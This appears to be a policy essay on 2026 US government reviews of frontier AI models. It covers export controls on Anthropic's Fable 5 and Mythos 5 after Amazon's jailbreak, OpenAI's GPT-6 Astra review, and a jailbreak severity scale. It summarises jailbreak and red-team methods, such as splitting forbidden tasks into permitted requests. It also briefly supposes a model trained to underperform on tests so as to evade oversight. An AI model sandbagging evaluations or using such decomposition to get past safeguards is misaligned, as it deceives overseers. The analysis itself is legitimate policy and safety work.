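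The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what remained unknown about it in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*. The unknowns included which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By early December, apparently no version had been published and no revision had been announced. AI companies had signed a further set of voluntary commitments, the Accord, with Trump in late September.

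### GPT-6 Astra's path to release

The government has reviewed at least one model since it finished the framework. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, is the best documented case, though the public record covers only some of the steps.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it planned to delay the model's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI may have contacted the administration about Astra earlier. Officials had briefed companies three days before the announcement, but the companies still didn't know how to approach the government, how long a review would take or who would have access to their models.

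Under the order, the government would next test Astra against the classified benchmark, and the NSA director would decide whether it was covered. No public statement gives the result. Astra would probably be covered because it could break into a hardened browser and operating system, but this is inferred from OpenAI's tests, since the government's are secret.

**Government access.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed the review in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He called it a "productive process" and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." Nobody has said how long it lasted. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so a full 30-day review would have had to start by 4 August, the day of the White House briefing. Either the review took less than the 30-day maximum, or the government had the model before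 most companies had seen the finished rules.

**Trusted partners.** OpenAI has not said whether the government helped choose the testers who first got access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra before release, so the US review did not keep the model from at least one foreign government. This partly answers Conner's question about foreign governments.

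OpenAI justified the release under its own Preparedness Framework, which contains its Critical threshold, and didn't mention the government's review in its safety announcements of 1 and 3 September. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the review changed anything. Officials may have found a problem that OpenAI fixed, or they may have found nothing.

### The case for secrecy

A test loses value when developers can see it in advance. Model training draws on huge amounts of public text, so a published test can end up in the training data by accident. Suppose a model can really solve a share *s* of the tasks, and has memorised the answers to a share *c* that leaked. Its measured score is

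$$s_{\text{measured}} = c + (1-c)s$$

If the threshold is 50%, a model that can solve 40% of tasks will score 55% once a quarter of the answers have leaked, and the government will designate it needlessly. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, so it built a private version.

A developer that wants to avoid the label could instead train its model to fail the leaked tasks while leaving the underlying skill mostly intact. The measured score would then be (1 − *c*)*s*, so a model that can solve 60% of tasks would score 45% and avoid the label. Missing a capable model is the more dangerous error, and publication makes it easier to cause.

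A good test of hacking ability is also useful to hackers. It shows which techniques the NSA considers dangerous and perhaps which defences it expects to fail. If the tasks rely on unpatched flaws, publishing them reveals those flaws to attackers. Running a test can also produce dangerous material, such as the two zero-days that Astra found while taking OpenAI's private test.

These are good reasons to keep the tasks and detailed results secret, but weaker reasons to hide the level of ability that counts as too much. The NSA could describe that level without revealing the tasks, much as OpenAI's Critical threshold describes dangerous abilities in two sentences. Developers could then estimate roughly how close their models are to the threshold, but would have little to train against.

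None of this explains why the White House is withholding the framework, which isn't classified. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons, according to *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. It could have a reasonable one, since details of how the government stores unreleased models might help someone steal them, but officials could remove those passages and publish the rest.

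### The case for publishing the rules

Developers need to know during development whether a model is likely to be covered, so that they can leave time for a review. They can ask the government, but only if they know about the framework. Semafor reports concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefings may not volunteer because they know too little about the process. If so, the secrecy weakens the scheme, because the NSA needs the developer's help to test a closed model before release. After release, it can test the model by using it like any other customer.

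Large firms know much more about the threshold than small ones. Three of them commented on the draft, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Nolan found that smaller and open-source labs feared customers would prefer closed models that seemed "government-approved".

The complaint is stronger for some firms than for others. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, and a firm far below the threshold loses little by not knowing where it is. A firm approaching the threshold for the first time loses more, because its larger competitors know what officials will ask for. Security companies that want to be trusted partners may lose the most, because early access to a model like Astra is valuable and there are no published criteria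 for becoming a partner.

Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. This is the main concern of Protect Democracy, a non-profit that asked four federal agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued them on 1 September. The group's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the names of participants, the legal authority and the criteria for granting access. It explicitly excludes the classified benchmark and thresholds, so the government could release everything requested without revealing the test.

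Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the public can't tell whether decisions rest on security or on "undue influence, favoritism, or other concerning criteria". It adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. This is a reason to check whether officials have favoured anyone under the framework, but it doesn't show that they have.

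The group also argues that delay would make disclosure pointless, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and officials apply the framework to each one. It contrasts the government with OpenAI, which published a 37-page account of the Hugging Face break-in about six weeks after the incident. Outside researchers still can't find out whether the government tests for that kind of failure. The suit asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order, to speed up disclosure, but the framework was still secret six weeks later.

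The Federation of American Scientists proposes changes that would keep the benchmark classified. Liu objects that the NSA writes the standard and judges models against it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess how the government evaluates models. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

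The two proposals address different problems. The research centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money, so they could plausibly catch a badly designed test. But they work for the same defence agencies whose judgement they would be checking, and would be poorly placed to expose political favouritism. Published criteria for partners would help more against favouritism, because a rejected hospital or security firm could compare itself with those that got in. Liu concedes that outside assessment would take extra time and resources, and the review lasts only 30 days.

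Some critics object to the NSA having any role. Nolan quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, who wants a civilian agency to do this work "where it can be seen and questioned". That agency would probably have less expertise, since few civilian agencies know as much about breaking into computers as the NSA does.

### Whether the scheme is voluntary

The label itself is not voluntary, because developers can't opt out of NSA assessment. Breaking Defense (2026) raises this objection and quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, making the same one. But the NSA would struggle to assess an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, so a developer that refused would mostly risk receiving the label after release. The 30 days of early access would no longer matter by then, but customers and other agencies might still treat a covered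 model differently.

Participation is formally voluntary, and neither the order nor any leaked part of the framework contains a penalty for refusing. The law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless called the order "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications" in the title of its *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and events in the months since have supported that description.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and the controls lasted 18 days. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June at the government's request, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Altman against releasing it without approval. Neither step depended on section 3,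 so the clause against mandatory licensing did not prevent either one.

A developer deciding whether to take part can weigh the delay against the risk of refusing. If a review adds *k* days to a launch, and refusal carries a probability *p* of a forced suspension lasting *L* days, then taking part costs fewer days when

$$k < pL$$

With *L* at 18 days and *p* at one in three, a developer should accept any review that adds less than six days. The real limit is probably higher, because withdrawing a product that people already use does more damage than launching it late. If Sacks is right that the 30 days need not delay a release, *k* is close to zero and almost any threat is enough to make a developer accept review.

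This makes Altman's "of course" hard to interpret. A company might accept such an undemanding review without pressure, because it wants the government's advice or goodwill. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source saying that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". In June, OpenAI accepted a limit it openly disliked, which is better evidence of pressure. Altman wrote to staff that the limit was "not our preferred long-term model".

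The administration's defenders can reply that the government acted in June, before the framework existed, and that a regular process may replace improvised demands. They can also argue that officials were responding to capability. According to a source in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government stepped in over GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" abilities. Both points may be right, but a developer that complies under pressure isn't complying voluntarily, even if officials apply that pressure for a consistent reason.

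Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the scheme amounts to soft compliance, because a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. That seems right for the few companies with models near the threshold. For other companies, "voluntary" is accurate in the sense that the government has asked them for nothing. There would be clearer evidence that leading developers can refuse if one declined a review, released a powerful closed model anyway and suffered no consequences, but no company is publicly known to have tried.

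## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The US government had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model before.

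### From release to shutdown

Officials were uneasy about Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive the restricted Mythos model. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The article also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before the Fable launch.

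Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls over foreign access to Mythos before officials learned of the jailbreak. A source close to the company said Anthropic had revoked a telecoms company's access without any such threat.

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a prompt technique that got past some of the model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that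 evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The deadline passed, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required a licence for access by "any 'foreign person' wherever located" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He gave no reason for the restriction.

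### Whether Anthropic refused to act

Trump's adviser David Sacks gave the first detailed account from the administration's side the next day, in a post on X. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the government asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after Amodei declined. Sacks also thought Anthropic was inconsistent, since it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

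In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government had described, only verbally, a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to review some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known.

| Question | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
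|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak unlock? | The workings of a cyberweapon | Minor flaws that other public models also find |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, Amodei would neither fix the flaw nor withdraw the model | No, according to a source close to the company |
| How much warning did it get? | Officials spent hours on Friday asking it to cooperate | A 90-minute deadline, with no details of the threat |
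| Was the release itself acceptable? | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway | The government had explicitly approved the release |

In the second row, the two sides may be describing the same conversation. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was "this is not a real issue". Anthropic may have thought it was explaining why the finding was trivial, while officials who thought it was grave heard a refusal. Keeping the product up past a 90-minute deadline was reasonable if Anthropic was right about the finding and reckless if Sacks was. The approval doesn't settle much, because officials gave it before anyone had told them about the jailbreak.

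It's also unclear what officials wanted Anthropic to fix. Blocking one technique is feasible, and Anthropic later did so. But Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently build. Anthropic had said the same when it launched Fable 5. It had planned for jailbreaks that were either narrow or very expensive to find, and kept customer data for 30 days to investigate them.

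Anthropic warned that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". A rule that withdraws any model with a narrow jailbreak would do that, since every leading model has some, but a rule that withdraws only jailbroken models as capable as Mythos would have affected very few in June 2026. Lutnick's letter doesn't show which rule he had in mind.

### What the jailbreak added for an attacker

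Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and published its results on the day the controls ended. In its own tests, Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. The weaker models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how someone could exploit a flaw, a detail missing from the statement of 12 June. Every model that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration:

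- from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8
- from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- from China, Kimi K2.7

If these results are right, this jailbreak would have given an attacker almost no help that wasn't available elsewhere. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest of Anthropic's model lines.

But Anthropic didn't report how many attempts each model needed or what hints it got. A model that finds a flaw on the first try is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it on the fiftieth. The tests also covered only what Amazon asked for, while a worried official would want to know the most that the same technique could extract. The obvious test is a task that only a Mythos-class model can do, such as the harder exploits in ExploitBench. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level ability, but it doesn't describe such a test in its post.

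Katie Moussouris, an outsider who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained. In her view, the researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders ask every day. Anthropic gave her the report, but she has her own reputation to protect.

Moussouris also signed an open letter that Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised that weekend. It had over 40 signatories by Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and later more than 100. The signatories asked Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to lift the order. According to SC Media, they argued that the jailbreak had enabled only secure code review, which they didn't regard as an offensive ability, and that defenders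 could already get similar help from GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi. They also described Fable's protections as so aggressive that security professionals had joked about them on launch day, according to Defense One (2026). They wanted future rules to be made democratically, with outside advice and enough time for companies to fix problems before enforcement.

The signatories' strongest point is that a hospital's security team that had built its work around Fable lost it overnight, while someone who wants to attack the hospital can still use Kimi. Their claim that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws is weaker. It may be fair for finding flaws, but for writing exploits it fits badly with the ExploitBench results and with Anthropic's own statement that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Anthropic's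 defence doesn't depend on this claim, because Mythos can be exceptional and Fable still fairly safe if the safeguards that separate them work.

### How a rule about nationality became a ban for everyone

US export controls apply to goods, software and "technology", meaning certain kinds of technical information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Companies normally learn from published rules which exports need a licence. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no period for public comment.

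BIS has sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) therefore found nothing new in the use of a letter, but called this order's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's country. Under this rule, an American firm that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in California has exported them to India. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so the order barred an engineer on a work visa from using Fable 5 but not a colleague with a green card. Anthropic employed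 people on work visas and may have needed some of them to fix the jailbreak.

Anthropic could not apply this rule to its customers. As the R Street Institute, a think tank, points out, a cloud service typically knows a user's email address and apparent location, which a virtual private network can disguise. It doesn't ask for nationality. Nor would a quick check have helped much. Suppose that a service has 10 million foreign users and a test that correctly identifies 99% of them. It would still let in

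$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100{,}000$$

people, each of them a possible unlicensed export with criminal penalties attached.

Many business customers had built Fable 5 into their own software, where an automated tool might send it requests on behalf of employees unknown to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that deemed exports could include this indirect use, and advised companies to trace every system that might call the models.

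The order itself banned only foreigners, and Anthropic extended the ban to everyone else. Reddie (2026) notes in passing, in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since an outage for hundreds of millions of people puts more pressure on officials than one for foreigners alone. But Anthropic probably could not have kept Fable 5 running for Americans that Friday night without breaking the order. This is less clear for Mythos 5, because its users were a limited set of known organisations that could perhaps have kept foreign staff from using it.

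Nationality was also a poor guide to danger. Under the order, an American criminal could have used the models but a British hospital's security team could not, and any American could have forwarded the models' answers abroad. Anthropic already barred users in China, so most of the people the order newly excluded were in allied countries or living in the United States.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

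Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions. The third rule below is the general one on deemed exports.

| Provision | What it allows | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| 15 CFR 744.22(b) | BIS can require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in listed countries, including China and Russia | The order covered every country, and Lutnick identified no military use |
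| 50 USC 4817(b)(1) | Commerce can set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security | The same section has an interagency and public-notice process, which Commerce may have skipped |
| 15 CFR 734.13(b) | A release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the US counts as an export | A model's answer may not release the technology behind it |

Four House members from both parties raised the first two difficulties in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had judged every developer's models by the same standard.

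The third difficulty matters most for other AI companies because it determines whether export law applies to ordinary chatbots. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might have meant to control.

The weights are the best fit, since anyone who has them has the technology itself. But users of a closed model never receive the weights, so a control on them would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly anyone else.

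The law defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item. BIS already controls certain hacking tools, so a model's answer that helped someone build one might count as technology. But Lutnick named no such item, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that his letter covered the models themselves, not particular answers.

The order restricted access to the running model, and the precedents on remote access are against Commerce. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions that BIS still had on its website, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, which would have little point if BIS already had that power.

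The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. If a rival can rebuild part of the technology from enough answers, then selling answers starts to look like releasing the technology. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says officials never mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak.

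Harvard Law Review answers by comparing a chatbot's replies to object code. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that people can barely read. A skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's reply one. This seems right as a reading of the current rules, though Congress would still have to deal with any harm from distillation.

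Lawyers disagreed about how strong the order's legal basis was. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the framework was at least plausible on its face. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on that basis. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

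Anthropic didn't sue over the order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a startup with employees in Canada, had used Fable 5 to build and run its platform. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under several statutes, and that Fable's output might count as "informational materials", which emergency sanctions law exempts from control.

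Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Judges usually won't decide a challenge to an order that no longer exists unless the government seems likely to repeat it, and no court appears to have ruled on the arguments. BIS can therefore still take the position that remote use of a model is an export.

### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by the Sunday after the shutdown. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday but later improved. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick in person while Amodei kept a lower profile. This reduced friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

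On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. His letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted those organisations' foreign employees as well as Anthropic's own. In practice, access now depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality. A French citizen at an approved American power company could use the model, but an American at an unlisted firm still couldn't, because Anthropic was restoring access only to listed firms. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

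Mythos 5 thus came back first despite having fewer safeguards, which makes sense given its users. They were vetted defenders, who don't need a jailbreak, and officials could check each organisation in advance. Fable 5 was for the public, so preventing misuse depended on its safeguards, and Lutnick's letter left the controls on it in place.

Anthropic added its new classifier to bring Fable 5 back. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, but that rate shows little about how it would handle a new technique. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. The classifier therefore does little to stop an attacker from finding those vulnerabilities, although it may stop people from using the technique for things that only Fable can do.

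Defenders pay for it in extra false alarms, though Anthropic gives no rate. Even a small rate can swamp the real catches. If a share *b* of requests use the technique and the classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the number of false alarms for each correct one is

$$\frac{f(1-b)}{0.99\,b}$$

If one request in 10,000 were misuse and the classifier wrongly flagged half a percent of innocent requests, it would stop about 50 innocent requests for each harmful one. These figures are hypothetical, and the true ratio could be much better or worse. But the ratio probably isn't low, because almost everyone who asks a model to check code has good reasons.

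Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, Commerce's own testing unit, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for Commerce, which had just spent 18 days treating the old ones as inadequate. Officials may have learned of CAISI's assessment only after they imposed the controls.

The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon and others. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Nobody has said publicly which of these steps satisfied him.

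### Which trigger was at work

Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 led to the order, but it can't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass, and only selected partners could use it, so the report of the jailbreak gave no new reason to restrict it. Lutnick must have restricted it because he was worried about what the underlying model could do, who was getting it, or the company that made it.

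Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, played down the jailbreak when he testified to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said this was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review, which he said the law didn't require. If the government had evaluated Fable before Amazon called, it is odd that officials let the model launch on Tuesday and demanded its removal on Friday.

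The day after the shutdown, an official gave a clearer capability test, telling Axios that other models weren't a national security threat because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official said any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. Around the same time, Digital Today relayed a report in The Information that the White House had no plan to extend the controls to other companies. The two statements were compatible only as long as no other company had a model that good, and one did within two weeks.

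| Model | Release | Evidence that it matched Mythos | Government's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Public, 9 June | Same underlying model as Mythos 5 | Export controls for 18 days |
| Mythos 5 | Selected partners, 9 June | 83.8% on CyberGym | Export controls, eased after 14 days |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, updated | 22 June | 85.6% on CyberGym | None known |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 partners, 26 June | Close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench | Request to limit the release |

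GPT-5.5-Cyber is the best evidence that the government singled Anthropic out. OpenAI updated it while Anthropic's models were still offline, and announced wider partnerships with organisations in countries such as France, Japan and South Korea, whose citizens the order had just cut off from Mythos. Axios got no explanation from the White House or OpenAI (*White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, 2026). The CyberGym scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the benchmark measures whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, and models differ more in their ability to write exploits. An official concerned about exploits could have had a principled reason to treat the two models differently, though no official has offered one.

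Three days after that update, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. In this case, no published jailbreak prompted the request. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that OpenAI had shown officials what Sol could do, and that customers needed government clearance to use it. About 20 partners got it at first, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026).

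OpenAI's own figures partly support the government's concern. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. Sol also found bugs in Chromium and Firefox, along with some of the building blocks of an exploit, but didn't turn them into a working attack, so OpenAI rated it below Critical, its top threshold. The government applied a stricter limit than that. OpenAI objected that such restrictions keep the best tools from defenders and should not become the long-term default, but it complied, calling this a short-term step.

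A capability trigger explains three of the four cases, and perhaps all four if officials had exploit writing in mind. A jailbreak trigger explains only Fable 5. A rule against Anthropic explains the first three but not Sol, unless the request to OpenAI was partly an attempt to look even-handed after two weeks of criticism. That motive is less likely because a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models became unavailable.

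The developer's identity still seems to have affected how harshly the government acted. Anthropic lost a product that people were already using and faced criminal penalties, while OpenAI got a request and a few weeks' delay. The administration says this is because OpenAI cooperated and Anthropic didn't. This has some merit, and it is easier to limit a launch than to undo one. But officials judge whether a company has cooperated, and they had old grievances against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already designated it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right. "They screwed us," an administration official told Axios. Sacks denied any link with the earlier disputes, which may be true of his own motives, but he couldn't speak for everyone involved.

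Most likely, officials worried about these models because of their capability and acted that Friday because of the jailbreak. Bad relations with Anthropic then made it easier to issue an order. The public evidence can't rule out that they played a larger role, because Lutnick never published a standard for comparing the cases.

Mayer Brown describes a way to create a capability trigger that would apply to every developer's models. Once BIS has identified the technical features that worry it, it could publish them in a holding category that export law already has for newly controlled items. A company could then test its own model against the list before launch. Under such a trigger, officials would have had to decide in advance whether reproducing known flaws was enough to count, or whether a model also had to write exploits. OpenAI would then have known whether the trigger covered GPT-5.5-Cyber.

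## A scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is

In June 2026 Anthropic and US officials disagreed about how serious Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was, and they had no shared way to measure it. In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). A government that wanted an exploit-based trigger could set it at one of the upper levels and leave less serious jailbreaks to the developer.

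Any trigger based on jailbreaks has to grade them by how serious they are, because every model has some. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proved in June that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

### The tasks that Fable 5 blocks

How serious a jailbreak is depends partly on what the developer was trying to block. Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort cyber requests into four categories. This makes them an example of the other exploit-based approach too, which is to restrict whole classes of task in advance.

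| Category | Examples | What the classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, sabotaging power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing software exploits, moving between machines inside a network, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
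| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic prohibits tasks that help attackers far more than defenders, though it concedes that the distinction isn't clear-cut. Defenders regularly practise evading detection and copying data out of a network. Anthropic blocks both anyway, because they can do so much harm and are so common in real attacks.

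The high-risk tasks are harder to deal with because their legitimacy depends on who is asking and who authorised the work, and a classifier can't verify either from the conversation.

One entry in that category depends on what other models can do rather than on the type of task. Fable 5 may look for flaws that other widely available models can find, but not for "high-uplift" flaws that they can't. Anyone applying this rule has to keep track of rival models' abilities, which change with every release. In September Anthropic set a simpler rule for the next version, Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 may search source code for flaws but not compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship programs. Defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the binary. A classifier can also tell source code from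 a binary much more easily than it can judge uplift. But attackers can read the source code of open-source software, which includes a lot of critical software.

Users can also break a forbidden task into permitted pieces. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually, such as a fix for a flaw and a test to verify the fix. Such a test usually has to trigger the flaw, as a proof of concept does.

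### The safety margin and its cost

The width of Anthropic's safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway, should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a request has a probability *p* of being harmful, letting a harmful request through costs *H*, and blocking a harmless one costs *C*. Blocking is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

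If a missed attack does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. About 99 in 100 requests at that threshold will be harmless. A more capable model raises the harm from a missed attack (*H*), so the margin should widen as models improve. Anthropic gave this reason for choosing a wider margin for Fable 5.1. The fallback to the weaker Opus 4.8 limits the harm from a false alarm (*C*), because the user still gets an answer.

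Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that Fable 5's safeguards, including those for biology and AI research, fire on about 5% of ordinary queries, and defended the tradeoff by arguing that the realistic alternative was using Opus for everything. The burden is probably heavier for people who work in security. The Resilient Cyber article describes a request to Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, which the classifier handed to Opus.

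A better classifier can reduce false alarms while keeping the margin. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though more than Claude Opus 5, another of its models.

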